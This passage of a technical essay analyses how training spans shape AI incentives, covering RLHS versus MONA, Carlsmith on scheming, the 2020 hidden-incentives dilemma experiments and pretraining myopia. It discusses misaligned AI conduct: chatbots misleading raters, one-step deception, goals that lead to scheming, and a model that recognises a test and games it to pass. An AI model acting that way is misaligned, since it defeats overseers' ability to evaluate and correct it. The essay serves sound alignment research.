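Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that pleased nearly everyone but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. The simulator didn't need to be especially good, since PPO still reached a benefit of 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes.

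Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Immediate ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the RLHF chatbot and 3.69 for the RLHS one. Once participants learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the RLHF chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the RLHS chatbot's was 3.71. Regret rates were 64 per cent for RLHF and 23 per cent for RLHS. These shops are simple, however, and a purchase can be judged by checking a table of specifications. The researchers acknowledge that outcomes with many stages would need more elaborate simulation.

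The simulated purchase falls inside the span because it happens before the update and depends on what the chatbot wrote, while a real customer's experience with a real television falls outside it.

RLHS and MONA address different problems, though their advice seems opposite because RLHS shows the rater an outcome and MONA forbids this. The immediate ratings in the shopping experiment are close to MONA's approval, and the MONA researchers describe the two methods as pretty similar. The experiment's result shows what can go wrong when the overseer relies on the model for information. RLHS removes the reward for misleading the rater but rewards the model for steering the buyer towards outcomes that look good in simulation. Developers want that steering in a shop, but in the loan task, steering whoever makes the decision is the hack. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future superhuman systems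 it will be safer to keep outcomes out of the approval and find other ways to catch one-step deception.

### Long-range behaviour from a short span

The company in the previous section immediately rewards actions that seem likely to bring long-term profit because, as Carlsmith notes, it does not have time to train a model on many year-long attempts. How far ahead the model learns to plan depends mainly on how far ahead the company forecasts when it evaluates actions.

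It is less clear what such a model would want. The MONA agent that writes thorough tests may care about working code, or only about approval for the tests. Carlsmith compares the company's model to an employee whose supervisor is very perceptive. The employee may do best in performance reviews by working for long-term profit without thinking about the supervisor.

Rewarding a model based on forecasts also makes it harder to control which long-term goal the model acquires. An evaluator may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will do great harm along the way. A reward based on the actual results could take that harm into account. Carlsmith thinks this reduced control makes developers more likely to accidentally produce the kind of goal that leads to scheming. The MONA researchers say their method does not directly address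 cases where a model learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. Even a model that is always updated within a minute of acting might therefore care about the company's position in three years.

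## When training rewards one episode for helping the next

An overseer who rewards forecasts brings later results into training on purpose, but training can also teach a model to help a later episode when nobody intended it. Carlsmith gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma played across days. Each day an agent either takes a reward of 1 for itself (defects) or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent (cooperates), and the developers call each day an episode. Agents that always cooperate get 10 a day after the first day, while agents that always defect get 1 a day. But today's agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever yesterday's agent did.

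If training pushes the agent to cooperate, a day is too short to be the incentivized episode. Whether training does this depends on the learning algorithm as well as the rewards.

### The 2020 test

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested several algorithms on a small version of the dilemma. The agent plays each round against its previous choice, which it cannot see. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1.

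| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | +1/2 | 0 |

An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability $p$ averages $-(1-p)/2$ per round, so always cooperating gives the best long-run average, 0, and always defecting gives the worst, −1/2.

The researchers nevertheless wanted the agent to defect. They were concerned about systems that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call this auto-induced distributional shift. A natural way to prevent it is to count only immediate reward, so they set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. An agent failed the test if it still cooperated more often than it defected.

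The policy was a single adjustable number that a formula turned into a probability of defecting. Under plain REINFORCE, the agents almost always learned to defect.

### Why a lucky day does not teach REINFORCE to cooperate

Carlsmith raises a doubt about this result in a footnote. Suppose today's agent has a 50% chance of having received a gift of 10 from yesterday's agent, so it expects 5 from cooperating and 6 from defecting. On a day with a gift, its reward is much higher than expected, so the update reinforces whatever it did. Cooperative policies lead to more days with gifts, so perhaps they get more reinforcement, at least early on.

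On average they do not. Let $B$ be yesterday's gift, which is either 10 or 0. The agent draws today's action at random from its current policy after $B$ already has its value, so the gift contributes the following to the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}[B\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)] = \mathbb{E}[B]\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}[B]\;\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = 0$$

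The middle step works because $\pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$ equals $\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a)$. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, calls this the Expected Grad-Log-Prob lemma. It is also why REINFORCE can leave out rewards from before an action. The same reasoning applies to yesterday's gift, because it arrives as part of today's reward but today's action had no influence on it.

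The numbers from the footnote show the cancellation. Suppose the agent cooperates half the time, the baseline is 5.5, and one adjustable score sets the probability of cooperating. Ignoring the learning rate, each update adds half the advantage to that score after cooperation and subtracts half the advantage after defection.

| Yesterday's gift | Choice today | Reward | Advantage | Push on the cooperation score |
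|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cooperate | 10 | +4.5 | +2.25 |
| 10 | Defect | 11 | +5.5 | −2.75 |
| 0 | Cooperate | 0 | −5.5 | −2.75 |
| 0 | Defect | 1 | −4.5 | +2.25 |

On days with a gift, an agent that cooperates gets a strong push towards cooperating, but an agent that defects gets a slightly stronger push towards defecting. The average push is −0.25 whether or not there is a gift.

The gift also cancels out if the agent already cooperates 90 per cent of the time. Lucky days are then common, and the agent cooperates on most of them. But each cooperation moves the score by only 0.1 times the advantage, while each defection moves it by 0.9 times. On lucky days there are therefore nine times as many pushes towards cooperation as towards defection, each one-ninth as strong for the same advantage.

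The argument concerns averages, so noise could still push an individual training run towards cooperation for a while. It also assumes that each day's action gets credit only for that day's reward. If the return covered several days with $\gamma$ above 0, the next day's gift would count towards the return for cooperating. The agent must also draw a new random number each day. If the same number decided both yesterday's choice and today's, gifts would coincide with cooperation, and the updates would favour cooperating.

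### How Q-learning can sustain cooperation

A Q-learning agent estimates how good each action is and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. In the 2020 test, each estimate was the average reward the agent had received from that action. The agent acted at random 10 per cent of the time, and $\gamma$ was again 0. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in the main text, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

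The result is weaker in the appendix, where 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate. The researchers started all 30 with an artificial memory of getting −1/2 for defecting, and set their previous choice to "cooperate". Without a start like this, the agents always learned to defect. Those that learned to cooperate were still cooperating after 50,000 steps.

We can work out the reason from the payoff table. When the agent acts at random, it picks each action half the time, so it takes its less favoured action on 5 per cent of all steps.

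| Agent's habit | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly defects | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| Mostly cooperates | +0.45 | −0.05 |

For example, if an agent mostly defects, and it defected in the previous episode 95 per cent of the time, then defecting earns it an average of 0.95 × (−1/2) + 0.05 × (+1/2) = −0.45.

Defecting earns 1/2 more whether the agent usually defects or usually cooperates. But Q-learning's estimates mix rewards from different periods, and the agent gets most of its experience of each action from periods when it mostly took that action. It therefore estimates −0.45 for defecting and −0.05 for cooperating, which makes cooperation look better by 0.4.

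This doesn't produce steady cooperation. While the agent is cooperating, its occasional random defections usually follow a cooperation and so earn +1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. When that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect regularly. Each defection that follows another earns −1/2, so the estimate falls and the agent can return to cooperating.

The two estimates therefore stay close together. If they are equal, both equal the agent's overall average reward, $-(1-p)/2$. An agent that cooperates 86 per cent of the time would value both actions at −0.07, which is about what Krueger and colleagues observed in the cooperative runs. In the other runs, they observed about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, close to the figures for an agent that mostly defects.

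In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners of this type in settings where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. They proved that if the learner's exploration fades out and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given that policy. If we treat the previous choice in the dilemma as a draw from the current policy, the only ratifiable policy is to always defect.

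The cooperative agents in the 2020 test don't contradict this, since they never stopped exploring and never settled on one policy. Bell and colleagues also derive conditions on how often a learner that never settles can take each action in the long run. In the dilemma, those conditions don't rule out a learner that cooperates on nearly every step and keeps returning briefly to defection. So a proof about where a learner can settle doesn't show that it will defect.

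Q-learning also shows a gap in the earlier exact definition of the incentivized episode. Read narrowly, the definition gives a one-day episode for both Q-learning and REINFORCE, even though Q-learning can sustain cooperation. Counting every update that an action influences would be too broad, because yesterday's gift also changes individual REINFORCE updates.

A better rule is to count a later update if the earlier action's influence on it makes training favour or discourage that action on average. Under REINFORCE, the influence averages to zero, so the span remains one day. Under Q-learning, the influence can make training favour cooperation, so the span is longer.

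### Selection among several agents

An outer loop is any selection among models, checkpoints or settings that happens on top of the gradient updates. Krueger and colleagues added one called population-based training. It trains several agents side by side and ranks them after a set number of steps, called the interval. It then overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of agents from the best 20 per cent and slightly changes every agent's settings (here, the learning rate).

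Each agent still learned by REINFORCE with $\gamma = 0$, and its rank depended only on its reward in the last step of the interval. Even so, many agents learned to cooperate. Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents, and cooperation was more common in larger populations and with shorter intervals.

Population size matters partly because selection can only copy agents that are already in the population. The researchers drew each agent's starting number from a standard normal distribution, so each agent has about a 1.4 per cent chance of initially cooperating more than 90 per cent of the time. A population of 1,000 starts with about 14 of these agents, while a population of 10 usually has none. Shorter intervals between rounds of selection allow the cooperators to be copied before REINFORCE trains them to defect.

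Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step. This is surprising, because an agent always gets more on a single step by defecting. It happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so receives the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues give an example with five cooperating agents, one of which switches to defecting. Selection happens after every step, and there are no gradient updates. They follow the example for two rounds and say that the cycle then repeats. If we carry it further under the same rules, however, the defectors disappear:

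| Round | Rewards of defecting agents | Rewards of cooperating agents | Defectors after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1/2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | +1/2, −1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −1/2, −1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1/2 | 0, 0, 0, −1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1/2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The new defector does well for one round at its own predecessor's expense, and selection copies it. Each defector then has to play against its own earlier defection, and falls behind the agents that cooperated throughout. (The −1 in round 4 belongs to an agent that selection has just turned back into a cooperator.)

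Scoring agents over a longer interval can also produce cooperation. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that applied REINFORCE to the total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as one would expect if the outer loop was responding to the delayed benefit itself.

The same effect appeared in supervised learning, where a model makes predictions instead of choosing actions for reward. The model had to predict two random numbers, A and B, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for B, A would be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but removes A's variance from the error on the next, so it lowers the total error if that variance exceeds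 0.25. Ordinary training kept the prediction for B low, while population-based training with large populations often pushed it up.

### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, in which several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy at every step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round. A learner that cooperates therefore gives the benefit to a competitor and lowers its own rank.

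Context swapping reduced cooperation and its supervised counterpart to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With Q-learning, no agent came to cooperate most of the time.

It didn't work in a simulated news recommender. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in the article's topic, and users used the service more when they liked what they saw more. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click, and the service chose what to show based on those predictions. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 networks each, with and without population-based training, which selected networks for accuracy every ten steps.

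Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster. Often only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The researchers also compared networks at equal accuracy, which makes it less likely that the extra change was just a side effect of faster learning. Above 60 per cent accuracy, networks given population-based training changed their users more than ordinary networks did, but at low accuracy they changed them less.

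Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes when added, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues point out that the copies of the news service diverge, so a good recommendation in one may be a bad one in another. Context swapping therefore seems to need environments that stay interchangeable, which is hard to ensure in a service with real users.

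### A version for language models

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the researchers behind the 2020 test, proposes running the dilemma on language models. The test was built to compare learning algorithms, so it isn't obvious how to give a finished model the goal. One could describe the game in a prompt, but the results might depend heavily on the wording. The researcher prefers to fine-tune the model in the game with $\gamma = 0$, and would regard cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign.

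The zero-mean argument supports part of this. If the fine-tuning uses REINFORCE, it pushes towards defection on average, so any cooperation that survives must have come from the model itself. But a reader commented that the model might be imitating cooperative people in its training text. Someone replied with a suggestion to use an invented language, which would make simple imitation less likely. The fine-tuning might also have been too short. And a capable model might recognise the game, since its training data probably includes the 2020 paper, and defect to pass the test.

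The proposal includes no experiments, and no one seems to have published results from running the test on a language model. The direct evidence still comes from very small learners.

### Selection by developers

Ordinary AI development also has outer loops, even without a formal population of agents. Developers can save checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in training, and release the one that scores best. They can also try several settings and keep the most successful. Researchers carry methods that worked into their next project, which Carlsmith calls "grad student descent".

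Carlsmith gives a deliberately unrealistic example, which he credits to Mark Xu. Developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each, updating them along the way, and keep the agent that does best in the last game. If an agent can do better in the last game by giving up reward in earlier ones, this process creates at least some selection for doing so. The agent might use the early games to try unfamiliar tactics, if the updates turn this experience into skill.

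Whether selection favours helping later episodes depends largely on how developers score the candidates. If they run every checkpoint on the same coding problems in a freshly reset environment, nothing a checkpoint did to its surroundings during training can make those problems easier. If they compare chatbots by how satisfied returning users are after a month, a chatbot can score higher because of how it affected those users in the first week. Selection then depends on a month of consequences, even if each gradient update is based on only one conversation.

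Carlsmith thinks that looser outer loops, such as researchers keeping methods that work, will generally be weak enough compared with gradient descent to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming. This is his opinion rather than a measurement, but there are good reasons for it. Choosing one model out of 1,000 provides at most about ten bits of information, as much as ten yes-or-no answers, and choosing one of 20 checkpoints provides about four. Gradient descent, by contrast, can adjust every parameter of a model thousands of times.

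Selection among finished models also can't create behaviour that none of them has. In the 2020 test, a large population contained cooperators from the start because one number determined the whole policy. Twenty checkpoints from one run of a large model may be very similar, and perhaps none has learned to sacrifice one task for another.

The 2020 results show that selection can overcome gradient updates that push the other way. But in those experiments, selection happened as often as after every step, in populations of up to 1,000. A developer who chooses among a few checkpoints at the end of training applies far less selection pressure. Selection could more easily favor helping later episodes if doing so didn't reduce reward in the current one, because gradient updates would then not push against it.

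Carlsmith's comparison is less convincing when developers select training settings, because a setting can change what the gradient updates reward. Suppose a team compares $\gamma = 0$ with $\gamma = 0.99$, or runs that end after one task with runs that continue through ten, and keeps whichever produces better results on month-long projects. The team chooses only once between two options, but every gradient update after that may credit actions with much later rewards.

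Anyone who examines the training settings can see a longer run or a higher discount factor, but not the choice of one checkpoint over another. To find out whether that choice favoured a model that helps later episodes, developers would have to test the model in situations where helping later episodes reduces its current reward.

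## Next-token pretraining: internal computation looks ahead, outputs have no consequences

In pretraining, the incentivized episode is much longer than one token for the model's internal computation and shorter than one token for its outputs, even though the model predicts one token at a time.

### Teacher forcing on a five-token sentence

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Rain fell on the roof", with one token per word. The model makes four predictions. The probabilities in the table are invented.

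| Text the model reads | Its likeliest guess | True next token | Probability given to the true token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | is | fell | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Rain fell | heavily | on | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Rain fell on | the | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Rain fell on the | ground | roof | 0.05 | 3.00 |

After "Rain fell", the model's most likely guess is "heavily". The program computes the loss from the 0.20 that the model gave to "on", then discards the prediction. The next row starts from "Rain fell on", not "Rain fell heavily", a practice called teacher forcing. The program can compute all four losses in a single pass because the whole sentence is known in advance. When people use the finished model, it samples a token and adds it to its context. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch between training and use among the method's weaknesses.

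Training pushes against shifting probability from "on" to "heavily", even though a full stop would probably follow "heavily" and full stops are easy to predict. If an update shifted 0.1 of probability this way, the loss in the second row would rise from 1.61 to 2.30. The other three losses would stay the same, because those rows would still contain the same words.

By the earlier definition, the incentivized episode for outputs is empty ($h = 0$), because nothing that a prediction causes can alter an update, so this kind of training is consequence-blind. In the previous section's supervised experiment, by contrast, a high prediction for B changed the next value of A. Predictions do not change stored text, at least if the text existed before training began (text written by earlier models needs separate treatment).

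Pretraining also does not directly correct faults that appear only when a model reads its own output. If a finished model tends to fall into loops when it reads its own text, for example, those loops never occurred in training.

### How later losses train earlier computation

Nearly all large language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer computes hidden states, which are lists of numbers, in a series of layers. A mechanism called attention lets the model use the hidden states from earlier positions at later ones, but not its earlier predictions. A training update can't change the word "Rain" in the training text, but it can change what the model computes when it processes "Rain", which may help it predict "roof" three rows later.

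Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show how this enters the gradient. They imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy of the parameters, $\theta_i$. Attention only reaches backwards, so the loss at position $j$ depends on the copies at positions 1 to $j$:

$$\ell(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_j)$$

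In a real model all the copies are the same $\theta$, so a small change to $\theta$ changes every copy at once. By the chain rule, the gradient is the sum of the effects of changing each copy separately. The copy at position $i$ affects only the losses from $i$ onwards, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, \dots, \theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_j)\,\Big|_{\theta_1 = \dots = \theta_n = \theta}$$

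For the sentence about rain, this sum has ten terms. Four of them pair a position's computation with the loss on its own prediction. These four lie on the diagonal of a grid with $i$ down the side and $j$ along the top. The six off-diagonal terms pair a position's computation with a later loss, such as the computation on "Rain" with the loss on "roof". A text with 1,000 predictions has 1,000 diagonal terms and 499,500 off-diagonal terms, though most of the off-diagonal terms may be tiny.

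The blog post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) gives an example of what a model can learn from the off-diagonal terms. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location. The location doesn't help predict the next word, which is almost certainly "is", but it may help predict a word several positions later. (The byline is doubtful, because the post thanks janus for reviewing it and explains that GPT-4 wrote most of the wording from a human's ideas.)

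If we treat the computation at one position as an action, its consequences include every later prediction that uses it. The losses on those predictions affect the training updates, so the incentivized episode for internal computation runs to the end of the text that the model processes in one pass.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

We can't infer how much the off-diagonal terms matter from the fact that they exist. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways an earlier hidden state can become useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is irrelevant to the present prediction but likely to help with later ones. In the breadcrumbs case, what is most useful for the present prediction also happens to be what later positions need.

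To tell them apart, the researchers trained some models without the off-diagonal terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but no later loss can shape them. Formally, the parameters $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

A model is myopic if, with the computation at earlier positions held fixed, no other parameters would do better on the present predictions. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model of the same design can reach. A small gap supports the breadcrumbs explanation, and a large one supports pre-caching.

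Wu and colleagues first built a task that should require pre-caching. The model reads 64 random numbers, $x_1$ to $x_{64}$. At each step it must output either the current number or, with probability $p$, the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model can compute and store each number's sine in its first layer when the number arrives, which doesn't help with that step's output, and then add up ten stored sines in its second layer at a later step. Without stored sines, the second layer has to compute all ten at once.

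At $p = 0.3$, the normalized loss was 0.0030 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training. A model that always answered zero would score 1.26. Even at $p = 0.01$, when any given sine has only about a 10 per cent chance of being needed, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training. Examining the hidden states confirmed that the ordinary model computed each sine as soon as the number arrived.

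The result was different when the researchers trained versions of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on ordinary language, using 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens.

| Version of GPT-2 | What the model can read from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hidden states trained for present and later predictions | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Hidden states trained only for the prediction at their own position | 3.40 |
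| Local myopic | Hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Bigram | Nothing | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12. Reading earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 compared with the bigram model, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or 94 per cent. So breadcrumbs account for nearly all of the benefit at this size. The myopic model is slightly better at the start of a text, where there is little to read, and then falls behind.

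The gap seems to grow with model size. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened steadily from 70 million parameters upwards. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result because they started from models that had already undergone ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap could reflect how much a large model had to relearn in a short time. The post by janus reports the same trend in models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but describes the experiments as preliminary and gives no figures. Wu and colleagues used short passages in all their language experiments, so their results can't show how much a model prepares for text thousands of tokens away.

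A third reason a hidden state can contain information that is useless for predicting the next token is that the same parameters operate at every position, so a model that learns to compute something where it helps will often compute it elsewhere too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing and divide the gradient into direct, pre-cached and shared parts.

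They applied the division to a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model tracked some squares that did not affect which moves were legal next. For these squares, the researchers estimated how far each part of the gradient had pushed the model towards its final representation of them. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing, 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and −4.69 to 2.74 for the direct part. Pre-caching contributed, but probably less than circuit sharing. Finding information about the future in a hidden state therefore does not show that a later loss put it there.

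Some tasks, though, require pre-caching. In one of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks, the model reads random tokens and must then produce the tokens that most often followed "A". At each token, it needs to record whether the previous token was "A", but this doesn't help predict the next token while the tokens are still random. Two-layer models with myopic training could not learn the task.

### Planning studies from 2025 and 2026

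Newer work looks for plans inside trained models and alters them to see how the output changes. In the best-known case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that the model represented the words "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, which it normally ended with "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

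Not all models have this ability. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It also produced a rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found no sign that it had chosen the last word in advance. In programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. For example, while writing a command to sort a list by its second column, it added a comma because it was planning to write the column number a few tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the plan, the model closed the bracket instead.

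*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a representation of a later word counts as a plan only if it causes the model to produce both that word and earlier words that suit it. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on the noun to come, "accountant". Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Suppressing its representations of the planned nouns made it choose "an" less often. Strengthening them in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models corrected many of their mistakes.

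Longer plans were rare in these models. The larger ones completed more than half of their couplets with a rhyme and often identified the rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise finds that information about an upcoming rhyme is easier to detect at the line break in larger models, but whether a model uses it there depends on its particular size and design. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025), how far a model looked ahead depended mainly on the task, and the distance was shorter where local grammar was enough.

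Most of these models had further training after pretraining, which might have taught them to plan. To check this, Nainani and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning and found that it already planned before tuning, but less effectively.

This kind of planning doesn't require outputs to have consequences in training. A person who writes "an" before "accountant" already has the noun in mind, so a model that works out the noun will predict the article better. The diagonal term for that one prediction is enough to reward this computation. When the model is later used to generate text, the same computation steers the text towards the planned word, even though the incentivized episode for outputs was empty.

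### Three senses of myopia

Whether pretraining is "myopic" depends on which property the word refers to, and the post by janus separates three.

| Property | What would count as myopic | Pretraining on existing text |
|---|---|---|
| How far the model thinks ahead | It does not consider the future at all | Not myopic: predicting a chess move may require working out the replies |
| What the loss covers | Training shapes each computation only for the next prediction | Not myopic: the off-diagonal terms cover the rest of the text |
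| Whether outputs have consequences | No effect of an output can change training | Myopic, or consequence-blind |

The post calls the first two cognitive myopia and value myopia. The name "value myopia" is a little misleading, because later losses can shape a computation without the model valuing anything. A reader objected that people who discuss myopia usually have another possibility in mind, that a model might output unlikely tokens to make later text more predictable. Pretraining gives no incentive for that, as the example of "heavily" showed.

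In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld illustrated the difference with a three-part model. Part $f$ interprets an input $x$. Part $g_1$ uses that interpretation to predict a first answer, $z_1$. Part $g_2$ uses the same interpretation and the true $z_1$ to predict a second answer, $z_2$.

Suppose $x$ is 10, and the two answers are the 10th and 11th Fibonacci numbers, 55 and 89. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so $g_2$ could easily compute 89 if it had the 9th number, 34, as well as the 10th. $g_1$ could encode the 34 in the decimals of its answer, as 55.0000000000034. But in training $g_2$ receives the true answer, 55, rather than $g_1$'s output, so the 34 never reaches it. The extra digits only make the first answer less accurate, and training removes them.

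Part $f$ differs because both predictions depend on it and both losses train it. If $f$ has limited capacity, it may keep information that helps predict 89 even if this makes the prediction of 55 somewhat worse. But training still doesn't push $f$ to make $g_1$ give a particular answer in order to help $g_2$. It would if the answer from $g_1$ were fed into $g_2$ during training and gradients could flow back through that answer.

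### Does the trade-off survive unlimited capacity?

In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus writes that a model "can and will implicitly sacrifice" accuracy on the next token for accuracy later in the text. David Krueger, who worked on the 2020 test in the previous section, asked whether this would happen even with infinite capacity, and requested a simple example. Oesterheld replied that it would not, and that he didn't think the post claimed otherwise. He thought the trade-off arises only because some intermediate computations serve both the next token and, say, the 20th, and have to prioritize one of them. Another reader also took the claim to be about limited capacity.

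The structure of the loss supports Oesterheld. The best possible prediction at each position is the true probability of each next token given the preceding text. Teacher forcing fixes that text, so a good prediction at one position never rules out the ideal prediction at another. A model with enough capacity, data and training could reach the minimum loss at every position at once. Each off-diagonal term would then be zero, because no small change to an earlier computation could lower a later loss.

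Real models fall short of this, but the sacrifice can still be small. Wu and colleagues estimated it for GPT-2 using the local myopic version, which could read everything the ordinary model had prepared but used its own computation only for the present prediction. Its loss was just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Larger models may sacrifice more, since they appear to do more pre-caching, but the paper reports this measurement only for GPT-2.

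Consequence-blindness doesn't depend on capacity, because a tiny model and an unlimited one both receive the same true tokens whatever they predict. But consequence-blindness in training doesn't constrain how the finished model behaves. The post by janus points out that a model that learns to predict power-seeking people will predict power-seeking actions.

### Context windows and packed documents

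The off-diagonal terms stop at the edge of the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. If a program cuts a novel into windows of 4,000 tokens and processes each one separately, a loss in the second window can't train computation in the first. Within each window, the number of later losses that can train a position's computation falls from thousands at the first position to none at the last.

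Using the model on longer texts later doesn't change the span of its past training. The span also doesn't grow if the program stores hidden states from one window for the next to read but blocks gradients between the two. The stored states are then trained only to help predictions in the first window, and the second window uses whatever in them happens to be useful, as in myopic training.

Many documents are shorter than a context window, so developers often pack several into one. Whether the incentivized episode for internal computation ends with the document depends on the attention mask, the rule for which positions can attend to which others. If the mask separates the documents, the episode ends with each document. If it doesn't, a loss in a cake recipe can train computation in the legal contract before it, even though an engineer may think of the two as separate examples.

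When the program picks documents at random, the contract contains almost nothing that helps predict the recipe, so the model can learn little from this cross-document gradient, perhaps mainly to keep old material from interfering with new. If the program places related pages together, such as successive chapters of one manual, preparing in one document for the next can improve the model's predictions. The span for outputs is empty in either case, because both documents existed beforehand.

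### Multi-token prediction

In multi-token prediction, the model predicts several upcoming tokens from one position instead of only the next. After "Rain fell", it might predict "on", "the" and "roof" at once. The loss on "roof" then trains the computation at "fell" directly, as well as through attention.

This changes how strongly training rewards looking ahead, but outputs still have no consequences, because the program compares every prediction with existing text. It usually doesn't lengthen the span for internal computation either, because the off-diagonal terms already reach the end of the window. Packing needs care here too. For example, *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts several steps ahead only where the target lies in the same packed document.

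Czinczoll and colleagues compared several methods on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Most methods that made hidden states more informative about later tokens also made next-token prediction worse. Their own method, which predicts the model's later hidden states instead of exact tokens, reduced this effect. It also raised accuracy on Countdown, a planning task, from 46.4 per cent to as much as 56.7 per cent. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that multi-token training only modestly reduced short-sighted computation.

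Noci and colleagues let the model feed its hidden states back into its own context several times before it predicts a token. Training compares these extra steps with the next few true tokens. Accuracy on small Sudoku puzzles rose from 78.0 to 93.5 per cent. The model produces some of its own later input here, but only as hidden states, and gradients flow directly through them. The ordinary tokens in the context still come from the training text, so a wrong guess about one of them doesn't affect what follows.

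### Sampling reasoning before the next token

Outputs do have consequences when a model writes out its reasoning before each prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a model the beginning of a text and had it write eight separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a prediction of what came next. A prediction received a reward of 1 if it exactly matched the start of the true continuation and ended at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then made the successful chains more likely.

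The model samples each reasoning token and reads it when producing the next, so an early token can affect the final prediction and so the reward. The incentivized episode lasts until the program grades that attempt, which may be thousands of tokens later. The program then discards the reasoning and the prediction and starts the next problem from the original text, so a prediction can't make a later problem easier.

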